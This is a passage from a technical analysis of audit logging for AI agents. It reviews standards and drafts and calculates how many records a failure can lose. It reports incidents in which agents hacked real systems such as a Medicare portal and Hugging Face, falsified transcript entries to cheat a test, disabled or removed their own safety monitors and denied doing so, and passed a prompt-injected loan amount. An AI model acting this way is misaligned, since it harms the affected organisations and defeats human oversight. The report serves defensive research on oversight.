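| Incident | When the agents acted | When the developer found out | When the affected organisation found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models in three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 24 July | From 27 July, when Anthropic sent notifications |
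| An earlier Claude model in other real systems | January 2026 | August or later | After Anthropic found the incident |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from an email sent the day before |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, through its own monitoring |

Anthropic told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. It began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and found three within a day of starting to review 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner.

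The review also missed a case because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for runs with possible internet access overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff came across these transcripts, which contained the January incident, in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

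In the Medicare case, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into the statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but it took another 29 days to contact the agency.

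OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. The staff who check that inbox daily saw the message about 35 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach, so a shorter W would have made no practical difference to when the government found out.

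OpenAI told the agency that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or deleted data. To check this independently, investigators would need the portal's own logs from 19 June, if the agency still had them.

Hugging Face found out much sooner because it had its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's software uses language models to separate real threats from routine security data, and that a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

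OpenAI had received warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion. According to its technical report, after an alert on 27 June, staff linked unusual network activity to a security test but advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline and added protections, and testing resumed on 7 July. The events leading to the intrusion began the next day.

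Incident response leaders had not yet understood the significance of the agents' message board. Knight Capital's staff had similarly received 97 accurate emails without recognising what they meant. OpenAI made the connection between its agents and Hugging Face's announcement only after a third alert, on 19 July, and further investigation the next day.

Routine monitoring can also come too late to prevent harm. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI reported that its internal system reviews agents' interactions within 30 minutes of completion and covers more than 99.9% of traffic. If an interaction lasts 45 minutes, its first action could go unreviewed for 75 minutes. The uncovered traffic comes from unusual or local setups, so a group of agents could go entirely unmonitored even when company-wide coverage is high.

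OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor raises a concern, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo it. If the agent has already sent an email, for example, a quick review can only prevent the next one.

### What the transcripts left unsettled

The Mythos 5 transcript contains the model's actions and its written reasoning, but investigators could not establish what the model believed. In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they thought they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too strong because the explanation relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

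Anthropic showed the results of individual tool calls to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such evidence as real for only about 1% of its actions. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mentioned the possibility more often but behaved much the same. It stopped trying to upload the package by its original route only when they told it unambiguously that the internet was real.

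An intent record can therefore show what an agent is about to do without reliably showing why. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably.

METR faced different problems when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was too much to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The data was also missing a small part of the communication and activity of the agents under investigation. The investigators had to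 reconstruct the timestamps, which may contain small errors, and they never learned why many of the investigated agents' runs ended early on 12 July.

Some entries were also false. The agents were trying to cheat on their assigned test and wrongly thought its scoring system would check their transcripts for cheating, so some found ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. METR found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts, or roughly 90, though all the falsification it saw was small in scale. A hash chain would not have exposed the false entries, as Dai and colleagues' test with aider showed.

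### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its coding agents had weakened systems that monitor for misbehaviour. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates them to 3 and 6 October. Zorz reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) that both agents were doing routine engineering work and had interpreted ordinary instructions as permission.

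In the earlier case, the monitor kept recording its findings, but its alerts no longer reached anyone. An investigator could have read the findings later, but nobody could act on them at the time. In the other case, the agent removed the monitor. It reported the work as finished without mentioning this, and when the user asked directly, it denied removing the monitor. If a harness had recorded that answer as the outcome, the log would have shown the monitor still in place.

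The usual calculation of λW doesn't cover the records lost when an agent turns off its log. If an agent takes two actions a minute and its log has a 10-second window, a crash destroys a third of a record on average. If the agent turns the log off and nobody notices for a day, 2,880 actions go unrecorded. This loss depends on how long the log stays off, and a faster disk doesn't reduce it.

OpenAI's agents must have left some records of their own work intact, because the company was able to describe their reasoning. But OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring turned off. The agent itself was still monitored, so an investigator could see from its record that it had launched the program, but would have no monitoring data on what the program did next.

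OpenAI has not established whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid monitoring. It plans to test this by rerunning the agents from the same points and examining the models' internal activity. The remedy for logging is much the same in both cases, because an agent that is able to turn off its monitor could do so by mistake or on purpose.

Neither incident triggered an automatic stop or received the severity rating that alerts OpenAI's security team immediately. The company has since updated an automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a documented case for how it will monitor each type of workload, and to shut down any workload that doesn't meet this requirement.

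### Incidents missing from the sample

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies whose agents caused them. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over a German wiki. Hugging Face, by contrast, published its own account before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The number of disclosed incidents partly depends on how hard companies look and how willing they are to publish, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail.

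A company that is willing to report an incident may still disclose too little for others to learn from it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes are insufficient for understanding incidents involving agents. They want structured information, such as the user's prompts, that would help others identify the causes. OpenAI gave METR access to that kind of detail but could redact non-public information from the published report. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

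The sample also over-represents incidents with good records. Anthropic and OpenAI save transcripts of their tests and can search millions of them months later, but a business that uses an agent to handle refunds may keep only a short log for a few weeks. Even Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts could find only runs whose text showed some sign of internet access.

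## What written rules require of software and agent logs

Most audit log rules that long predate AI agents leave the timing of records to the system's operator. Newer rules and drafts for AI give more detail on what a log should contain, but little on timing. These rules and drafts are easiest to compare on four points: which actions the log must cover, how soon a record must be durable, what must happen when logging fails, and who must write the record.

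### NIST's controls for logging failures

SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must apply it, and many companies choose to. Most controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, the organisation decides which types of event to log, but each record must include what happened, when and where it happened, who was involved and the outcome.

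NIST's control for logging failures, AU-5, covers software and hardware faults, failures to capture events, and full storage. The organisation must alert named staff and then take further steps, but it chooses both the deadline for the alert and the steps. NIST's examples of these steps include shutting the system down, overwriting the oldest records and no longer creating records. An organisation can therefore comply whether it stops the system or lets it run without a log.

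AU-5 also has five optional enhancements:

- a warning when log storage reaches a chosen percentage of its capacity
- an immediate alert for the failures the organisation considers most serious
- limits on network traffic, so that records don't arrive faster than the system can store them
- a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation, unless another logging system can take over
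- a backup logging system

NIST includes the two alerts in its baseline for high-impact systems, whose failure could cause severe or catastrophic harm. No baseline includes the shutdown, so it is optional even for these systems.

High-impact systems must also copy their records to a physically separate system, but the organisation decides how often, so a weekly copy would satisfy the wording. Another control lets only a limited group of privileged users manage logging. OpenAI's coding agents could not have weakened their monitoring so easily in October 2026 if they had lacked that kind of permission over it.

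### When the audit store is full

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, offer three responses to a full audit store. The product can stop recording new events, overwrite its oldest records, or block any action that would need a record unless an authorised administrator takes it.

An attacker can exploit all three responses to a full log store. Suppose each record takes 800 bytes and the store holds 10 gigabytes, enough for 12.5 million records. A script that makes 1,000 logged requests a second fills it in about three and a half hours. If the product ignores new events, the attacker can then work unrecorded. If it overwrites old records, the attacker can keep the script running until it has erased the evidence of the break-in. If it blocks actions, the evidence survives, but the service stops until an administrator frees space. An ordinary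 fault, such as a failed disk, could stop the service in the same way.

A warning at 75% of capacity would give administrators about 52 minutes to respond to this script. That may be enough during the day but not at night, so it is useful to limit incoming traffic as well.

Stopping an agent may also leave a task half done, such as charging a customer without placing the order. NIST's reduced mode would often suit agents better than a full shutdown. The agent could keep reading and drafting, but the harness would block emails and payments until logging resumed.

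The Common Criteria also let a product's developer promise that a stated number or share of stored records will survive full storage, a failure or an attack. This is close to a limit on losses, but it excludes entries that a crash erased from a buffer before they were stored.

### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its use. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Logs from those systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

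Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that develop the systems, and Article 26 to deployers, the organisations that use them. Both must retain the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. According to Zhao, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. An agent would probably be high-risk if it were used to rank job applicants, but probably not if it were used to edit software.

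None of the three articles sets a maximum delay for saving logs, prescribes a response to failed logging or requires an independent record. A system could save its log once a day without breaking an explicit time limit. But if it regularly lost important events, a regulator could argue that the log did not serve the purposes in Article 12.

### AIMS, OWASP and guidance from Singapore

High-risk or not, agents often act on someone else's authority, and that authority can be hard to trace afterwards. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and finds few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and contest it later.

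The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on part of this problem. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways for agents to prove their identity and permissions using existing standards. An IETF working group adopted the draft, and a version named AIMS (AI Identity Management System) replaced it in September 2026.

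The July text from the IETF (2026) requires durable, tamper-evident logs of authorisation decisions and of any later steps to restrict access. Each deployment decides how long to keep them. Audit events must record at least:

- the agent's verified identity
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource it wants to use
- the requested action and the authorisation decision
- the time and an identifier that links related records
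- any security or risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal or restriction of access, and the reason

This list does not include outcomes, so a log with all seven items could show that an agent had permission to pay an invoice but not whether it paid. The draft separately recommends that operators be able to reconstruct an agent's resulting actions, but that is not part of the minimum.

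The September version keeps the seven fields, and Zhao points out that they omit the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of security risks that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project published in December 2025, does recommend logging those arguments.

AIMS also distinguishes a user's confirmation from authorisation. If a user clicks "approve" in the agent's chat window, the agent's own software records the click. AIMS doesn't count the click as authorisation unless it is tied to a grant from an authorisation server. In Zhao's example, an agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email, but the authorisation server's complete log has no matching grant, so the email broke the company's policy.

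International guidance from a May 2026 conference in Singapore makes auditability one of ten principles for managing agents. It advises developers to log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outcomes, and plans the agent rejected. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping their records consistent. Like AIMS and the OWASP list, this guidance focuses on what to record and how to protect the records.

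### A draft that puts the record before the action

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, comes closer to a rule on timing. It requires high-risk systems to write a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, moves money or delegates work to another agent. A second record then gives the outcome. The previous version did not specify this order, and developers who had built software from it pointed out the gap.

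The draft requires the harness to write the intent record before it acts, but does not require it to wait until that record is saved to durable storage. A harness could therefore follow the draft, make a payment and lose the record in a power cut.

An auditor could not measure this delay from the log either, because the timestamps show when events happened, not when their records were durably stored. An optional timestamp from an outside authority proves that a record existed by a certain time. Sharif estimates that requesting one takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. Agents that take more than 1,000 actions a second may batch their records, as long as they preserve the order.

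If a crash interrupts the log, the agent must record the gap when it resumes. An investigator can tell from this record that actions may be missing from the log, but not what they were. In high-risk systems, a break in the hash chain must trigger an alert to the operator within an hour.

The draft lets an agent write its own records at the two lowest of five trust levels. At higher levels, it recommends leaving this to a separate component, such as a gateway that writes each record before forwarding the request. It also suggests storing a second copy under the control of a compliance team or outside auditor, and comparing the two copies hourly or daily.

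To protect personal data, records contain fingerprints of a tool's arguments instead of the arguments themselves. An investigator would need a separately stored copy of the request to find a refund's amount.

The draft's account of other rules is unreliable. It gives August 2026 as the start date for the AI Act's logging duties, although the EU had postponed them the month before.

### Proving which came first

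A harness can label a record "before execution" even if it wrote the record afterwards. The draft forbids this, but an auditor who has only the log may not be able to detect it.

*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026), another individual proposal, describes a way to check that a payment was authorised before it was made. The system that authorises the payment creates an unpredictable code along with its decision, and the bank refuses to pay without the code. If the bank's record contains the code, the decision must have come before the payment, whatever the two systems' clocks show. The code has to expire and work only once, or an old approval could be used for a new payment.

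This proves the order of the decision and the payment, but not that the record of the decision was durable. If the authorising system released the code only after saving its record, the bank's entry would also be evidence that the record was durable. Like request identifiers, this method depends on the bank's cooperation.

The proposal also requires signed records of refusals, which few systems keep. These records would let an investigator see what an agent tried to do, even if a rule stopped it.

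### Naming a second writer

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) focuses on who writes the record. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. If only one of the three agents kept a log, the user might not be able to tell which had made the mistake.

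In this design, the user's software, each agent and each outside service record their own part. An independent auditing service signs the records and registers important ones in a log that nobody can change undetected. It does so before the records leave their original system or "as soon as network conditions permit", but the design sets no limit in seconds. The design doesn't help if an outside service refuses to keep records or if all the parties collude.

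Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May to set up a working group on the subject. In August the group was still a proposal. Zhao recommends a simpler rule for future standards, requiring every deployment to name a second writer to record each type of important action and to routinely compare the two records.

### No published maximum delay

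None of these rules or drafts sets a maximum time between an agent's action and its durable record.

| Rule or draft | What the log must cover | When the record must be durable | If logging fails | Who writes the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Events the organisation selects | No limit | Alert staff, then take the steps the organisation chose | The system, with separate storage if high-impact |
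| Common Criteria | Events in the product's security requirements | No limit | If storage is full, ignore, block or overwrite | The product |
| EU AI Act | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | No limit | No rule | Not specified |
| AIMS | Authorisation decisions and access restrictions | No limit | No rule | Not specified |
| Sharif | Tool calls, decisions, delegations and errors | No limit, but some records must precede the action | Record the gap on restart | A separate component, recommended at higher trust levels |
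| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Conversations, actions, delegations and permission changes | No limit in seconds | No rule | Each party, plus an independent service |

Two standards could change this. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached its final draft stage in August 2026. A European standard on the same subject, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. Zhao could not obtain either text, so it is unclear whether they limit the delay. The European standard matters more for the AI Act because companies that follow it may be able to use it as evidence that they comply with the Act.

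The best argument for a fixed time limit on saving log entries is that outsiders can test it. AIMS requires durable logs but sets no deadline, so a harness that saves its log once a day might comply. With a limit of 10 seconds, an auditor could have the agent take a harmless action, cut the power 10 seconds later and look for the record. Buyers could also compare products whose default delays now range from milliseconds to minutes. Waiting for the disk would hardly slow a single agent, so speed is a weak objection in that case.

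Existing limits on delay vary with their purpose. British aviation guidance recommends buffering data for at most 10 seconds, American nuclear plants send data off-site at least once a minute during an emergency, and stockbrokers may report trades the next morning. Agents' speeds vary just as much, so the same delay can put the records of several actions at risk for a fast agent but hardly any for one that acts once an hour.

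The proposal for signed decision records recommends stating deadlines for completing work as a rule instead of a fixed time. The same reasoning applies to logs. A regulator could, for example, allow an average of no more than one unrecorded action per failure, and each operator would calculate the permitted logging delay from its agents' speed. The drawback is that operators would have to measure that speed honestly, including bursts and scripts that perform many actions in one call.

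A time limit for logging an action means little unless the rule names the failure that the record must survive, such as a program crash, a power cut or an intruder. The rule must also measure the time from when the agent acts, not from when the harness writes the entry.

Any delay in saving the record of an irreversible action, such as a payment, leaves some risk that the action happens and its record is lost. A rule that the intent record must be durable before the action begins removes that risk without setting a maximum delay. A maximum delay would still be useful for outcome records, which the harness cannot write in advance, and for reversible actions that don't justify a wait.

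### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Some AI laws set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally allows 15 days. The EU AI Act also generally allows 15 days for serious incidents involving high-risk systems, with shorter limits for the most serious ones.

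These periods start when the company learns of the incident, not when the agent acts. OpenAI's security team may not have documented the Medicare breach until 54 days after it happened, and a 72-hour deadline might have started only then. A company could therefore report on time even if its log was slow, incomplete or unread for weeks.

The retention period also matters because companies may discover incidents months later. Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 incident until August or later. A company that kept its logs for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, could have deleted the evidence by then.

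## Calculating whether the rules suffice for a fast agent

No published rule sets a maximum logging delay, so operators have to work out how much delay is acceptable for their own agents. That depends mainly on how many irreversible actions the agents take while the records are still in temporary memory.

Suppose n agents share a log, each takes λ actions a minute, and a fraction p of those actions are irreversible. If each record takes W minutes to become durable, a failure destroys the records of nλpW irreversible actions on average.

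If 1,000 agents each act 30 times a minute and 1% of their actions are irreversible, together they take 300 irreversible actions a minute, or five a second. These figures are assumptions, and real agents seem to be slower. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected 432,510 tool calls from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The average request took 4.3 minutes and 10.8 tool calls, or about 2.5 calls a minute. Anthropic classed 0.8% of the calls in its own sample as irreversible. At those rates, 1,000 agents would take 20 irreversible actions a minute.

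| Delay (W) | One fast agent | 1,000 fast agents | 1,000 agents at observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 milliseconds | Less than 0.0001 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| 1 second | 0.005 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 seconds | 0.05 | 50 | 3.3 |
| 5 minutes | 1.5 | 1,500 | 100 |

The last column combines two groups, developers' coding agents and the customers of Anthropic's API. It also doesn't show how widely the number of tool calls varies between requests. Half the requests that Zhu and colleagues collected needed two tool calls or fewer, while one in 100 needed at least 113.

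The count n should include only agents that are working. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined a day of activity in three deployed applications, including 35,037 sessions of a coding agent, and found that sessions spent far more time idle than running. If only 100 of 1,000 open sessions are active, the exposure is a tenth of the figure in the table, but the full figure applies if a scheduled job activates all 1,000 at once.

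Giving each agent its own log doesn't reduce the long-run loss. If 1,000 separate logs each fail once a year and lose an average of 0.05 actions each time, the yearly total is 50 actions, the same as for one shared log that fails once a year. But the losses are spread out, so no single failure erases the recent history of every agent.

### When the action stops the log

The formula assumes that a log failure is equally likely at any moment, but an agent's own action may cause the failure. An agent might delete the wrong disk, run a script that uses up the machine's memory, or change a network setting that cuts off the log server. The action that investigators most need to see would then go unrecorded because it stopped the log, much as the break-up of G-REDL's gearbox probably stopped its flight recorder.

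Suppose that in a share s of log failures, an irreversible action stopped the log before the action's record was durable. Each of those failures loses at least that record, so the average loss becomes s + nλpW. For one fast agent with a 10-second window, nλpW is 0.05. If the agent causes one log failure in five this way (s = 0.2), the average loss is 0.25, five times as high.

A shorter window reduces s only if the record becomes durable before the damage reaches the log. If a deletion takes two seconds to disable the log, a one-second window saves the record, but a ten-second window may not. If the action disables the log immediately, the record survives only if the harness made it durable before executing the action.

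Losses cluster around a failure even when the action doesn't cause it. Shaw found that clients had received all seven lost decisions between 2 milliseconds before and 75 milliseconds after the command that killed the database. The main test, with the database's normal setting, lost none of 125,112 decisions. Shaw doesn't treat those as independent trials, which would put the chance of losing a decision below about one in 40,000, because only decisions made close to a failure were at risk and most kinds of failure occurred only five times. Five failures without a loss are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a loss in up to 45% of failures.

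The logging delay also tends to grow when agents are busiest. Suppose an agent spends half its time taking 10 actions a minute with a one-second delay, and the other half taking 50 a minute with a 19-second delay. Multiplying its average speed of 30 actions a minute by its average delay of 10 seconds gives five exposed actions. The true average is eight, and if the log fails only during busy periods, it is nearly 16. An operator should therefore measure the delay under heavy load and use the speed and delay from the same period.

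### Shorter buffers and backup power

The Civil Aviation Authority advised aircraft operators to keep buffers to 10 seconds or less. For one fast agent, a 10-second buffer would expose an irreversible action in about one failure in 20, which many businesses might accept. For 1,000 such agents, it would expose 50 actions. Reducing their combined exposure to that of one agent would require a buffer 1,000 times shorter, or 10 milliseconds.

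A short buffer limits how many recent entries a crash or power cut can destroy. It doesn't help if logging stops while the agents keep acting, and it may not save the record of an action that stops logging.

Backup power protects entries only from a power cut, and the database in Shaw's test lost decisions even though the power stayed on. How long the backup must last depends on what else loses power. If the agents and the log run on the same machine, the backup only has to last until the buffer is empty, which takes about a second on the device that Ahmad and colleagues built. If the agents run elsewhere, they may keep acting after the log server loses power. A 10-minute battery would then let the log record another 3,000 irreversible actions by the 1,000 fast agents, or give the operator 10 minutes to stop them.

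### Making only irreversible actions wait

HardLog, a system by Ahmad and colleagues, delays rare critical events until their log entries are safely stored, and saves other entries within 15 milliseconds. An agent harness could treat irreversible calls as critical. Of the 500 calls that 1,000 fast agents make each second, five would have to wait. The record of an irreversible call would then survive a crash, even one the call caused, as long as the harness had recognised the call as irreversible.

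Researchers disagree about how easy that is. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a task's share of reversible actions depends on its tools and is known before the agent starts. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers sorted 536 tools into five classes according to how completely someone could undo their effects. For 481 of these tools, they also derived a class from hints published by the tools' developers, and it differed from their own label for 118. If calls above a certain class needed a person's approval, using the hints instead of the researchers' labels would remove that requirement for 20 tools and add it for 41.

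The researchers' labels aren't a reliable standard either, since they are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the labels.

Whether someone can undo an action also depends on its details and on what happens afterwards. A database query that begins with SELECT usually only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. Restoring a saved copy of a file undoes an agent's edit, but it may also erase what a colleague has written since.

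Waghmare and Sufi's classifier treats unknown calls as irreversible. This default could cause long delays if a person has to approve every such call, but if the harness only has to save a record first, a wrong classification delays the call by a few milliseconds. A harness could therefore wait for the record to be saved before every call, except calls to tools known to only read data, as long as the log can handle the volume.

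A short limit for the remaining calls reduces the harm when the harness mistakes an irreversible call for a reversible one. If it did this for half of the irreversible calls by the 1,000 fast agents, 2.5 calls a second would proceed before their records were durable. A crash would then destroy an average of 25 of those records with a 10-second window, but only 0.04 with a 15-millisecond window.

### Holding the effect until the record is safe

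*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's outward effects, much as xsyncfs does for ordinary programs. A proxy between the agent and its tools releases an action only after the decision permitting it is durable in a signed log. Some effects occur as soon as a tool runs, so the system has to record the decision permitting them before the tool starts.

This protects the intent record from a crash, but not the outcome record. If outside services take a second to reply, a crash that stops all 1,000 fast agents leaves about five irreversible actions in doubt, however fast the log is. The proxy also doesn't pass its request identifier to the tool, so a crash while the proxy is releasing an action can make the action happen twice. Arslan's other version relies on the agent's own software to wait, and software that ignored a refusal could act anyway.

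A record may also be durable on one machine but missing from its backup. When Arslan killed the main log server while it was receiving data and switched to the backup, one in 40 confirmed writes was missing. The incomplete log still passed verification.

The details that make an intent record useful, such as a payment's recipient and amount, may also be private. Zhu and colleagues removed all messages, tool inputs and tool outputs before publishing their data. The remaining data is enough to study an agent's speed, but not to find out who received an email.

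Beshane stores fingerprints of requests instead of their text, but warns that a fingerprint doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess. Refunds under $1,000 have fewer than 100,000 possible amounts in cents, so if a log stores an ordinary fingerprint of the amount alone, a computer can try them all almost instantly. The details would be better protected if they were encrypted and someone outside the team that runs the agents were given the key. Privacy is a good reason to restrict who can read a record and how long the operator keeps it, but delaying the record by 10 seconds doesn't make it more private.

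### What waiting costs

If an agent makes 30 calls a minute, waiting 5 milliseconds for each record adds 0.15 seconds a minute, or 0.25%. Arslan measured a median of 5.39 milliseconds for checking and recording one action at a time. With 256 actions at once, the median rose to 65.9 milliseconds, far above Arslan's target of 25. But even that delay would add only two seconds a minute, or 3.3%, at 30 calls a minute. Speed is therefore a weak reason to delay recording individual tool calls.

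A shared log may still be too slow to record every call. Beshane's logger handled about 243 durable records a second regardless of the number of threads, and going from one thread to eight raised the wait from about 4 milliseconds to 32. Shaw's system handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer while answering 99% of them within half a second. Neither could record all 500 calls a second from the 1,000 fast agents in one log, but either could easily record the five a second that are irreversible.

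Using several logs helps. With four customers, each with a separate log, Shaw's laptop completed about three times as many decisions as with one. A faster disk would help less, because the disk accounted for only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds that each entry kept the next one waiting. Most of the rest was spent sending messages to the database and preparing the entry.

The argument about speed is stronger for scripts. *RECEIPT* (2026) examined 91,469 tool calls that coding agents made for six developers. Of these, 52,953 (58%) ran a shell command, which can start a script that acts as fast as the computer allows. The script at Meta that computed checksums for 816 folders finished in 0.36 seconds. If it had waited 5 milliseconds before each folder, it would have taken about 4.4 seconds, 12 times as long.

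Waiting once before the whole script adds only 5 milliseconds, but a single entry isn't enough for a script that deletes files. The harness could have the script list every file it will delete, save the list as one durable intent record, and then let the script delete only those files. For emails and payments, the operator could block direct connections from scripts and make them use a gateway that records each request before sending it.

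### When the log falls behind or stops

A log that can't keep up leaves more and more actions exposed. Suppose the 1,000 fast agents produce 500 entries a second and the log can save only 400. After a minute, 6,000 entries are waiting, about 60 of them for irreversible actions. If the harness instead makes agents wait whenever the queue reaches 400 entries, no entry waits more than about a second, and about four irreversible actions are exposed.

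Slowing the agents down prevents the log from discarding entries and keeps the delay from growing, but a crash still destroys whatever is in the queue. The records can also conflict if a program stops waiting. While one supporting service was down, Shaw's fail-open client stopped waiting for decisions on 65 calls after two seconds and ran them with a gap marker, but the decision service later recorded a decision for each one. An auditor could count those calls as both checked and unchecked. Shaw suggests sending the client's deadline with each request so that the service can refuse a request it can't record in time.

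If logging stops altogether and 1,000 fast agents keep running, they take 300 unrecorded irreversible actions a minute. A system that fails closed prevents this by refusing to act when it cannot log. Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing passwords and encryption keys, already works this way. According to HashiCorp's *Audit Devices*, Vault completes a request only after at least one of its enabled logs has saved the entry. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* says a network outage can therefore make Vault stop responding. HashiCorp accepts this because ignoring a blocked log would give attackers an opening.

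A second log greatly reduces the risk that a logging fault will halt useful work. A single log that is unavailable 0.1% of the time would stop the agents for about 43 minutes a month. If two logs fail independently and either one is enough, both are unavailable for less than three seconds a month. Logs that share a power supply or network will both be unavailable more often. Investigators will also need to search both logs, because either may hold entries that the other lacks.

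If the harness switches to a reduced mode that stops only irreversible actions, the other 99% in the illustration could continue. Some tasks, however, would soon reach a step that depends on a paused action. Stopping may do more harm than a missing record for a few actions, such as sending safety warnings. An operator could list these actions in advance and let them run with a gap marker.

Failing closed prevents the next action, but it doesn't show what happened to one already under way. When Xu made evidence writes fail, the action had already reached its target. In that case, someone still has to check the target system.

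### Limits checked before the action

Stockbrokers can report trades a day late partly because automatic checks block certain orders before they reach the market. Such checks take little time. Arslan's system applied a set of rules, including a risk limit, in 0.01 to 0.02 milliseconds and spent much longer reading and writing the log.

Arslan tested the system on 50 invented loan applications with a lending limit of €5,000. When the model's instructions omitted the limit, the model approved six loans above €5,000. An agent without the system paid all six. The system refused them because a separate program checked the amounts, and its log only recorded the reason. Arslan acknowledges that the ordinary agent would also have refused all six if it had included the same three-line check.

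In another test, software approved every application automatically, and the system paid four loans with stated amounts that the applications didn't support. One application asked for €40,000 but contained an instruction that made the model report €4,000, which was under the limit. The log was complete and passed verification, but the payment was wrong. Even a suitable limit prevents harm only if the figures it checks are correct, and it doesn't improve the records of the actions it allows.

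### A budget for unrecorded actions

An operator can combine these rules by choosing K, the maximum number of irreversible actions it is willing to lose from the record in one failure. Then nλpW must not exceed K, so the agents together may take at most K/W irreversible actions a minute.

With K set to one, the limit is 4,000 actions a minute for a 15-millisecond window, 60 a minute for a one-second window, six a minute for a 10-second window, and one every five minutes for a five-minute window. The 1,000 fast agents take 300 actions a minute, so they would need a window of 0.2 seconds or less. At the observed rates, a three-second window would be short enough.

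Under a cap of six irreversible actions a minute, agents could still take all six in one second, and a crash just afterwards would destroy all six records. A stricter limit counts the irreversible actions whose records the log hasn't yet confirmed as durable, and makes the next one wait when the count reaches K. If the log slows down, the agents slow down too, and if it stops, they can take at most K more irreversible actions. This requires a log that confirms when each record is durable, as Beshane's does. All the agents also have to share one count, because 1,000 agents with a limit of one each could still lose 1,000 records.

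For actions that could damage the log itself, such as deleting a disk or changing network or logging settings, K should be zero. The harness would then have to save the intent record before acting, in a place where the action couldn't destroy it. For other actions, K should depend on the stakes, because losing the record of a $450 refund matters less than losing the record of a deleted database.

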